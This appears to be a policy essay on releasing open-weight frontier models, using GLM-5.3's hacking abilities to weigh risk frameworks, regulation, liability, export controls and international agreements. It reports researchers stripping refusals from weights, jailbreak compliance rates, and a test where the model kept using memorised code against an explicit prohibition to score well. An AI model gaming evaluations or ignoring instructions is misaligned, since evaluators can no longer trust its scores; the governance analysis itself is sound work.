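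Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives more of the results. On ExploitBench's flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on the same 41 tasks in July, and it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 Flash turned two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention, which makes its early release look more serious.

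Anthropic's complaint about safeguards applies partly to open weights in general. Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training comes with the weights. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to weaken the refusals and found that the model kept most of its normal abilities, which is consistent with studies of other open models. So comparing GLM-5.3 with a monitored Claude service is fair if the question is which tool a criminal would choose, but it doesn't show that Z.ai was more careless than other developers of open models.

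Both companies had a commercial reason to describe GLM-5.3 as powerful. Z.ai wanted customers, and Anthropic sells closed models, which offer control as one of their main advantages over a cheap open competitor. Their agreement about its abilities is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is, so tests by others are especially useful. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that competes with China.

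The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated network attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

But Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. It asked the model to find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. This could make a model look better at finding flaws than it is, because it can compare the altered code with the version it remembers. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests, so the comparison with them still holds. But a developer deciding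 whether to publish needs tests on code the model hasn't seen.

### Was the delay mainly publicity?

On launch day, Z.ai said its model was too good at hacking to publish yet, alongside a score that put the model ahead of Anthropic's. Such a claim is also good advertising. Moonshot had also taken eleven days to publish K3's weights, but did not present the delay as a safety measure.

Some details support the suspicion. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, so it probably didn't expect the results to change its plans. The model card doesn't include the evaluation's findings. The delay was also short for a thorough outside test. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 in the 22 days after its release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared about three weeks after the weights did. If Z.ai had given CAISI the weights on launch day and held them back from everyone else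 until mid-September, it could have read the results before deciding whether to release them.

The delay could still do some good whatever the motive, because even two weeks' notice of a flaw helps programmers repair it. If programmers repaired 5 per cent of the outstanding flaws each week and users installed the repairs, two weeks would take care of about 10 per cent of the flaws and three months about half. Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Mythos Preview, in a restricted launch that was also good publicity for the company. It offered the model to selected defenders in April, and they found more than 10,000 flaws before an open model with similar abilities appeared in late August.

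A delay can also set a precedent. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. He isn't neutral, since Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai and thanks him in it for his comments, but his claim seems right. If customers and officials come to expect a delay, the next developer may have to explain why it didn't wait. They could also reasonably expect it to say beforehand what would stop the release and to publish its findings afterwards.

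### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026, about three months after GLM-5.3 came out. They adapted it from a more general framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Many precautions in the earlier framework, such as checking customers' identities and filtering the model's output, work only while the developer hosts the model, so they looked for measures that don't depend on hosting.

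It recommends that developers consider four things together. The deployment environment is where and how people will use the model, and whether anyone supervises them. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from a spy agency to an honest user who makes a mistake. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. Societal resilience is how well people can withstand the harm and recover from it. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more danger than society can absorb.

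The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have maliciously altered. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and ordinary safety measures.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer uses staged release, structured access or downloads for approved users.
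- **Red:** The risk is unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release. If it discovers the danger after publishing, it has to rely on hosts, defenders and others to limit the damage.

Tse and colleagues argue that these thresholds should be set at a lower level of ability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because an open release reaches everyone at once and nobody supervises how they use it. Even criminals who can't fine-tune a frontier model can download a version that a professional team has stripped of its safeguards.

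A developer has good reason to set a lower risk threshold for open release, but it should not count the same danger twice. If it tests the model with its refusals working, it should lower the threshold to allow for people removing them. If it removes the refusals before testing, the results already include that danger, and the threshold should be lower only because more people can use the model and nobody is watching them.

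The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a closed service's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempted misuse, an open model's stop none, and the same number of people try. The open model then does as much harm as a closed model for which each successful misuse is ten times as damaging. If the closed safeguards stop only half the attempts, the factor falls from ten to two. The right difference between the thresholds therefore depends on how well closed safeguards work, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed systems can also fail.

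### Applying it to an invented model

Suppose a developer has trained a coding model called Heron. With its safeguards intact, it completes 5 of 100 test attacks on the software that runs water pumps and factories. It completes 30 after testers remove its refusals and fine-tune it. The best open model already available completes 10 after the same treatment.

Heron runs on a rented server, where nobody has to keep records. A few groups could fine-tune it themselves, and any of them could share the altered version, so the relevant capability is 30, not 5. Resilience is poor because many waterworks use old software and take months to install fixes. The added danger is large, but fixes could remove much of it, so yellow seems right.

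The developer could keep the weights private and let the makers of pump software use Heron on the developer's servers to look for flaws in their code. It could also ask an outside laboratory to repeat the worst-case tests. Six months later, if most waterworks have installed the repairs, Heron might move into the green zone even though its weights haven't changed. If they haven't installed them, Heron should stay under restricted access. The developer can't publish the weights and still rate Heron yellow, because the restrictions that made the risk tolerable would be gone.

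If the tests had instead shown that Heron could seriously help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the model would belong in the red zone, because society wouldn't become much more resilient in six months.

The assessment of Heron also depends on which society the developer considers. Tse and colleagues discuss the resilience of the "receiving society", but published weights reach every country. German waterworks might install the repairs in six months while those in a poorer country do nothing. A developer that looks only at its own country, or at its richest customers, will publish too early for everyone else.

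Without numerical thresholds, honest developers could also disagree about the zone, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Their framework should improve each developer's estimate, but the most optimistic developer can still decide for everyone.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so people who publish frontier weights helped choose the precautions, and other Chinese developers may find them easier to accept than rules from abroad. But Z.ai also has an interest in rules that its own products can pass. The framework presents Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but does not include the model's zone or the results of its safety evaluation.

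In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a research group in Brussels, also proposed that access depend on risk, with several steps between closed and open. The main difference is that they want government AI safety institutes to lead in developing thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Tse and colleagues leave more to the developer, which weighs the added risk of a release against its benefits. Özcan and colleagues also put the burden on the developer to show that it can release the model safely, and accept that some models may never qualify for any open tier.

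In principle, the Brussels proposal does more to give others a say. An institute that doesn't sell models has less reason to lean towards publication, and if every developer used its thresholds, the most optimistic company could no longer set its own. However, the proposal doesn't give numbers for the thresholds either, and the institutes have different priorities. A Chinese developer may well refuse to let CAISI decide when it can publish, especially while other parts of the American government are considering restrictions on Chinese models. Z.ai is probably more likely to follow the weaker framework, since it helped write it. A network of institutes that included a Chinese one might combine the advantages of both, but developers would still have to agree to wait for its results, or governments would have to make them.

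### What hosting platforms can do

After publication, the websites that distribute the weights and the companies that run the model for customers are best placed to limit misuse. Tse and colleagues want them to take over some of the checks a closed developer would make, such as verifying customers' identities and watching for misuse.

A developer can arrange some of this in advance through its licence. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence is close to the MIT licence but adds a clause that applies above $10 billion. IlSoftware.it reports that certain companies offering the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a set threshold. The requirement presumably covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments, but not most of the smaller hosts that a criminal might prefer.

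Hugging Face lets publishers require people to request access before downloading a model, but Z.ai didn't use this option for GLM-5.3. Requiring requests would have kept out some casual users and left a record of who had the file. A determined group could still have used a false name, and an approved user could still have posted a copy. The model's page soon listed 37 compressed versions by other people, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original often disappear when someone uploads an altered version.

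A platform can also apply the same rule to competing developers, which no single developer can do. If Hugging Face refused to list any frontier model without an independent worst-case test, a careless developer would have to arrange one or give up the main place where people look for models. The developer could still post the weights on its own website or on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, so the rule would reduce the model's audience without preventing its release. The rule would also make Hugging Face another private company deciding for everyone, although it could reverse a mistaken refusal the next day.

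## What governments can require, forbid or fund

A government can forbid everyone in its territory to publish a model, whereas a site like Hugging Face can only refuse to list it. As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. China has drafted a licensing rule for its largest and best models, but it plans to grant the licence automatically to companies that want to publish.

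### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and it covers any developer that offers one in the EU. Developers have to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the training data summary. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and describe the model's design under a free licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires large users to make a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence has that requirement, so it probably doesn't qualify.

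A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. Article 51 presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice that much, so at least a few open-weight models exceed the threshold.

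None of these duties requires the Commission's approval before a release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model. If it ordered a recall of published weights, the developer could be made to take down its own copy, but copies that others had already downloaded would remain. The Act does little about people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes far less.

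Enforcement may be difficult too. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, doubts that the EU has the staff and the political will to assess so many Chinese open-weight models, and warns that thorough assessment might be required but not carried out.

### The United States

In July 2024 the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence so that it could act if the risks grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and called the decision whether to release one "fundamentally up to the developer", which is the arrangement critics of open release object to.

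In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. Officials explained the details to the leading companies in a closed meeting on 4 August. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported an exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to American press reports summarised by Xinhua, China's state news agency, the programme covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House may never publish the framework, so its exact scope is uncertain.

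Congress has mostly discussed which open models people should use. On 1 September it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. The bill would promote American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, is hostile to the bill but quotes Evans's press release on its purpose. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses, and it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

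Some states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and makes no exception for open weights. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety plan and, before launching a model, report how they assessed catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law lets the state block a model's release. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed stricter duties, and Just Security describes an intense backlash against its inclusion of open models. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

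### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't stop a company from publishing model weights for users abroad. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). China would prohibit the export of six and restrict the export of the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

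The draft's restricted list would cover a large model's core technology, including its weights, if training took at least 10^26 operations, the model has at least two trillion weights, or it ranks in the global top ten. ChinaTalk points out that the top-ten condition could cover many models, because the draft counts rankings on safety, training efficiency and number of requests as well as on performance, and doesn't name a ranking body.

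Companies would need a licence to export restricted technology. But according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce promised automatic licences for open release, which would let companies export almost as soon as they filed. The rules wouldn't cover anything already public, and selling access to a model that stays on the company's own servers wouldn't count as an export.

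A company that wants to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's servers may need an ordinary licence, while a company that releases the same weights to the whole world gets a licence automatically. This makes sense if the aim is to protect trade secrets and win foreign users, but it is a backwards way to prevent misuse, because the bank is one identifiable customer and a public release also gives the weights to criminals.

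The prohibited list is more relevant to safety. It would include AI-driven generation of malicious code, which the ministry fears someone could use against infrastructure, defence and government systems. AI that helps find security flaws would only be restricted. GLM-5.3 can find flaws and turn them into attacks, so it isn't clear which list would cover a model like this. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to judge a product by its real functions and intended use rather than by what they call it. If officials interpreted the prohibition broadly, Z.ai might be unable to publish GLM-5.3's successor.

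In November the catalogue was still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state media account's 22 October announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and foreign licensing. Registration therefore delayed them by less than a week.

| Rule | Which models | What an open-weight developer must do | Can officials stop publication? |
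|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Test, reduce risks and report incidents if above the threshold | No advance approval, but they can order withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, mostly for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments | No |
| White House framework | Closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities | Nothing | No |
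| China's draft catalogue | 10^26 operations, two trillion weights or global top ten | Register now and get an automatic licence later | Yes, for prohibited technology |

### Mandatory testing

A testing mandate would require developers to give a government laboratory the weights some weeks before publication. The British and American institutes already do this kind of testing. If the law required only the test, the developer would still decide whether to publish, but would find it harder to do so after a bad result that officials knew about.

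The White House framework applies its tests to closed models, which companies can switch off, but exempts open ones, even though nobody can switch them off after release. The irreversibility of open release suggests the opposite priority. The exemption has a reasonable defence, because tests of closed models show roughly what open ones will be able to do some months later. American officials also can't make the Chinese developer Moonshot hand over its weights. They can download and test a Chinese model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but by then the result can't affect whether the developer publishes.

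Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models rather than a ban on open weights, and The Straits Times calls the exemption a setback for him. Under his approach, the law would restrict models based on what they can do, whether or not they are open. It would still affect open developers more, because a closed developer whose model did badly in review could add filters and monitoring, while an open developer might have no fix that would still work once the weights were published. The approach would also suit Anthropic, which already has governments test its models.

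A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would rely on disclosure and private audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from certain causes. Independent auditors would check every six months whether the company was following its plan, so a company with a weak plan could easily pass. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop models, so it might override laws like California's.

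The strongest objection to mandatory testing is the delay. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished creating it. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a law can leave the tests to an institute that updates them. The delay to releases is harder to avoid. GLM-5.2 was the leading open model for only about six weeks, so a 30-day test would have taken up most of that time unless Z.ai's rivals had to wait too.

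### Licensing above a threshold

Under a licensing system, a developer can't publish a model until an official agrees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the American government in effect created such a system when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, because it showed that it could and would take a model off the market. The order came in a secret letter after the launch. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says a proper system would need a published standard linking test results to restrictions. Without one, a developer can't know what would lead officials to refuse permission, and the public can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike.

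A licensing law also has to define which models need a licence. Computing power is easy to define, but it can be a poor guide to danger. A common estimate of the operations used in training is

operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, so its training would reach 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens. If it used all its weights for each token, 6 trillion tokens would be enough. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is known to have crossed 10^26. The Chinese draft probably also counts total weights because models like K3 use only some of their weights for each token, though a developer could avoid that condition with a model of 1.9 trillion weights.

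Neither measure would have detected the jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, because the jump came from further training of the same base model. A better law would use size or computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones need a licence. It would also have to cover later versions of a model that had already passed.

Announcing a threshold in advance can encourage developers to release models before it takes effect. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies have an incentive to rush out large models before the draft becomes final, because published technology will be exempt.

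The most serious objection to licensing is that officials have reasons to refuse too often. Hardly anyone will notice if they refuse a model that would have helped a thousand hospitals, but everyone will know who is responsible if a model they license helps someone start an epidemic. The government could also abuse its licensing power to suppress a model whose answers it dislikes. A right of appeal and a deadline for decisions would help, but a court may be reluctant to overrule officials who cite secret evidence. Given these problems, licensing would probably be justified only for models that could cause a catastrophe.

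### Liability

Under a liability rule, nobody has to approve a release, but the developer pays for the harm. A court decides liability afterwards, when it knows much more than anyone did at release. If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it could no longer ignore the harm to strangers.

The obstacles to suing a developer are practical. A victim has to show which model the criminal used, and in the attack on Taiwan's government even professional investigators couldn't tell. A Chinese developer may have nothing in the victim's country for a court to seize. And no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion plans a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most the $5 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $50 million. If it expects to earn $100 million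 from the release, it will go ahead. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem if insurers could price the risk, which nobody has measured.

The strongest argument against full liability is that it would also prevent releases that do more good than harm. Suppose a release earns the developer 2, benefits others by 15 and does harm worth 10. The world gains 7, but a developer that pays for all the harm loses 8, so it keeps the weights private. Open developers are especially likely to face this problem because they can't charge most of the people they help.

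Under a negligence rule, the developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping worst-case tests that its competitors run. Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and they could start from voluntary frameworks like the one from Concordia AI and Z.ai.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model is probably exempt. Courts may have to decide whether a company that gives away weights to attract cloud customers is engaged in a commercial activity.

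### Export controls

American export law mostly doesn't restrict published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. The rule didn't cover open-weight models, and the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

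Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain weights after publication. That is a good reason not to chase copies, but it does little to justify leaving the first upload unregulated, since a single company controls that upload and could wait for a licence.

According to Lawfare, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The Harvard Law Review describes the order as a letter telling the company that it now needed a licence, and raises the question of whether answering a query from someone abroad counts as an export. The American order treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, although published weights are still not controlled. The Chinese draft does the opposite, treating the transfer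 of weights as an export but not access through a service.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones come before a model is published. A government can limit sales of the chips that developers need for training, or stop rivals from distilling closed models. It could also forbid its cloud companies from renting processors for training to developers that publish models without testing them. These measures make the next model slower or more expensive to build, but they don't affect models that are already public.

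American officials threatened sanctions after Moonshot released K3, but Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government's complaints were about fake accounts and smuggled chips, not open weights. Both would have been just as wrong if Moonshot had kept K3 closed. Punishing them may be justified, but it doesn't stop a company that breaks no rules from publishing an equally dangerous model.

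Export controls may also encourage the releases they are meant to prevent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang explain that China compensates by publishing models for developers worldwide to improve, and that open weights also let Chinese chip makers tune their hardware to the models. Controls on closed models also increase demand for open ones. Lawfare reports that Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's borderless access within a day of the Fable order, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen the day after.

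### Bans

A ban could apply to publishing weights, hosting them or using them. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for countries that want control of their own technology. The answers depend mostly on which of these activities the ban covers.

A ban on publishing weights is the easiest rule to enforce, because it applies to a few known companies that want to stay in business. However, a government can enforce it only against domestic developers. If the American government had forbidden its companies to publish weights in 2025, gpt-oss would not have been released, but K3, which was developed abroad, still would have been.

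Governments can also try to ban foreign models. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would have banned imports and exports of AI models between the United States and China, including open-weight ones. Such a law could make Together AI stop hosting K3 and keep American banks from using it. But it wouldn't stop a criminal in Ohio from running the model on a rented server in another country, or affect a foreign spy agency. The strongest objection to this kind of ban is that it would take the model away from law-abiding defenders while attackers kept using it.

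Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes a ban on foreign models for a similar reason. He thinks Chinese open models fill a gap that America's leading laboratories have left. He also cites an Axios source close to the administration who said leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* compares a ban to the punitive American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices for Americans, and warns that other countries would retaliate.

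These are good arguments against a general ban on foreign models, but weaker ones against a ban on hosting a particular model that tests have shown can help amateurs make a virus. Few companies need that ability, and a hosting ban would at least slow down people without their own servers.

A US ban on publishing model weights would face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights because people can't read them the way they read source code, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

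Some scholars in China want to ban the release of narrow categories of models. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to forbid publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control at a roundtable in May. Companies would only have to file notice for basic models, strategic models would face a security assessment and export controls, and core technology affecting national security would mostly stay private. The October draft has a similar structure, but its automatic licences make the middle level much less strict than Chen's.

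### Paying for safer open models

Governments can also try to change which models people choose. They could pay for filtering training data and for worst-case tests, or give computing time to developers that agree to these measures. This funding doesn't require foreign companies to agree or take away anyone's access to models.

Public funding for safer open models can protect their users quite well, but it does little for the victims of people who want a dangerous model. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also on average twelve times as likely to let an attacker take them over. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open, resisted these takeovers at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open models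 can be fairly secure. A hospital that chooses a model like gpt-oss is safer, but a fraudster has no reason to choose it.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade to get safer models. The leading American laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, any laboratory that used the exemption would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute, a conservative research group in New York, thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American ones.

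The trade addresses the worry that closed developers would use a safety agreement to get rid of cheap competition, because they could cooperate only if they kept supplying some of that competition themselves. A schedule also lets defenders know when to expect a new model. If the scheduled models were well behind the closed frontier, each would add little risk.

But the institute itself calls its target narrow. The models have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and hard to use to copy a laboratory's best work. Chinese open models are four to seven months behind, so a published American model would have to be nearly as recent, and models at that level already have serious hacking abilities.

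The evaluation also has to bind a laboratory whether its model passes or fails. A laboratory that would rather sell access has little reason to prepare a model carefully for publication if it keeps the antitrust exemption when the model fails. If it loses the exemption instead, it has a reason to press for an easy test. The government could address this by choosing the evaluator and letting a laboratory that fails substitute an older model. The trade would still not bind companies that have no use for the exemption, such as Moonshot.

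### Paying for defences

Governments can strengthen defences that work no matter who released the model. They can pay hospitals to replace old computers, fund the programmers who maintain open-source software, and require companies that make DNA to check orders and customers. They can start without a treaty. Even if the dangerous model never appears, the newer computers and maintained software will still protect people against ordinary criminals, and the DNA checks will guard against bioterrorism that doesn't involve AI.

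Better defences also make more models safe to publish, so a government that favours open release has as much reason to fund defences as one that fears it.

The main objection to government funding for defences is that the public pays for a risk that developers create. A levy on large developers could cover the cost, though it would miss foreign ones. A harder problem is that defences take years in some fields, and more money doesn't always speed them up. One country's spending also doesn't protect people elsewhere. If a rich country checks every DNA order and a poor one checks none, someone can order from the poor one, and any resulting epidemic will reach both. Paying for checks abroad may be the cheapest way for the rich country to protect its own people.

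### The most permissive country decides

A government can restrict publication only within its own jurisdiction, but published weights can be downloaded across borders. If the EU and the United States forbid a model's release and China permits it, Europeans and Americans can download the model the day it is released there. The unilateralist's curse then applies to governments, because the outcome depends on the one most willing to allow the release.

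Under the earlier assumptions, suppose three governments each decide whether to allow publication of a model worth −1, and each wrongly permits it 16 per cent of the time. If permission from one is enough, the model can be published 40 per cent of the time. Requiring permission from all three almost eliminates that mistake, but the governments then wrongly block a model worth +1 in 40 per cent of cases. If two of the three must agree, they make each mistake about 7 per cent of the time.

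Governments aren't neutral judges of a release, and a government may count only the harm to its own people. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population and China about 17 per cent, so if an epidemic killed evenly across the world, either government would overlook most of the deaths by counting this way. A country can more easily keep the gains from a release for itself. Cheung and Wang cite the Chinese scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards and rules along with them. A government that expects such influence will permit some releases that a neutral judge would refuse.

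Requiring American, Chinese and European consent for every release would introduce its own bias. The United States could refuse Chinese models to protect American companies, and China could refuse models that criticise the Communist Party. Smaller countries might lose the most, because many have no frontier developer and depend on what others publish. They would lose access to each vetoed model without having had a vote.

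Companies can also move. The Chinese start-up Manus relocated to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. According to ChinaTalk, the October draft would let them treat such deals as exports and control them, because it covers any transfer of domestic technology to a foreign owner. China can therefore act against developers that leave for looser rules, which would be harder for a country with less power over its companies or more respect for their right to leave.

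### Arrangements that could reach all three

The AI Act already applies to Chinese, American and European developers if they want European customers. Large companies often accept such rules because losing those customers is expensive. That threat is weaker against a developer that gives its model away. If a start-up with no European office ignores a fine, European companies may stop hosting its model, but Europeans will still be able to download the weights from a website elsewhere.

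The World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, aims instead to help developing countries catch up in AI, and the Chinese ministry promises members easier technology exports. The organisation could give these countries some influence over what China publishes. But it is unlikely to prevent the release of many Chinese models, because access to them is its main benefit.

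The most promising arrangement is probably a narrow agreement between the United States and China, with the EU joining through its existing law. Nearly all the developers that matter are in those two countries. They disagree about chips, distillation and trade, but neither wants terrorists to have a model that can design a virus. The Chinese ministry justified its draft partly by the danger from non-state groups and said it wanted to work with other countries on the spread of AI and the loss of control over it. Each government could agree to prevent its companies from publishing any model that gives more than a set level of help with biological weapons, and leave models below that level to national law.

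An international agreement not to publish the weights of dangerous models would be easier to check than most arms control agreements. States can hide missiles, but published weights are available to everyone, so anyone could download a suspicious model and test it. By the time others discovered a violation, however, it would be permanent, so the agreement would have to work by deterrence. Because a government could claim that thieves had leaked the weights, the agreement would also need rules on how securely developers store dangerous models they haven't published.

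Preventing mistakes as well as violations would require the governments to test models before release. Chinese and American companies won't want to give their unpublished weights to each other's governments. Each country's institute could instead run an agreed set of tests at home, perhaps with observers from a third country, and share the results. The institutes would need to keep some biology questions secret, because a detailed test for weapons knowledge would help someone trying to make a weapon.

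The agreement would also have to deal with newcomers. If twenty countries could train frontier models, one of them would probably stay out of the agreement. Controls on advanced chips help limit how many countries can train such models. These controls are also one of China's main grievances against the United States, so Washington may have to choose between slowing Chinese developers down and getting Beijing's help in restraining them.
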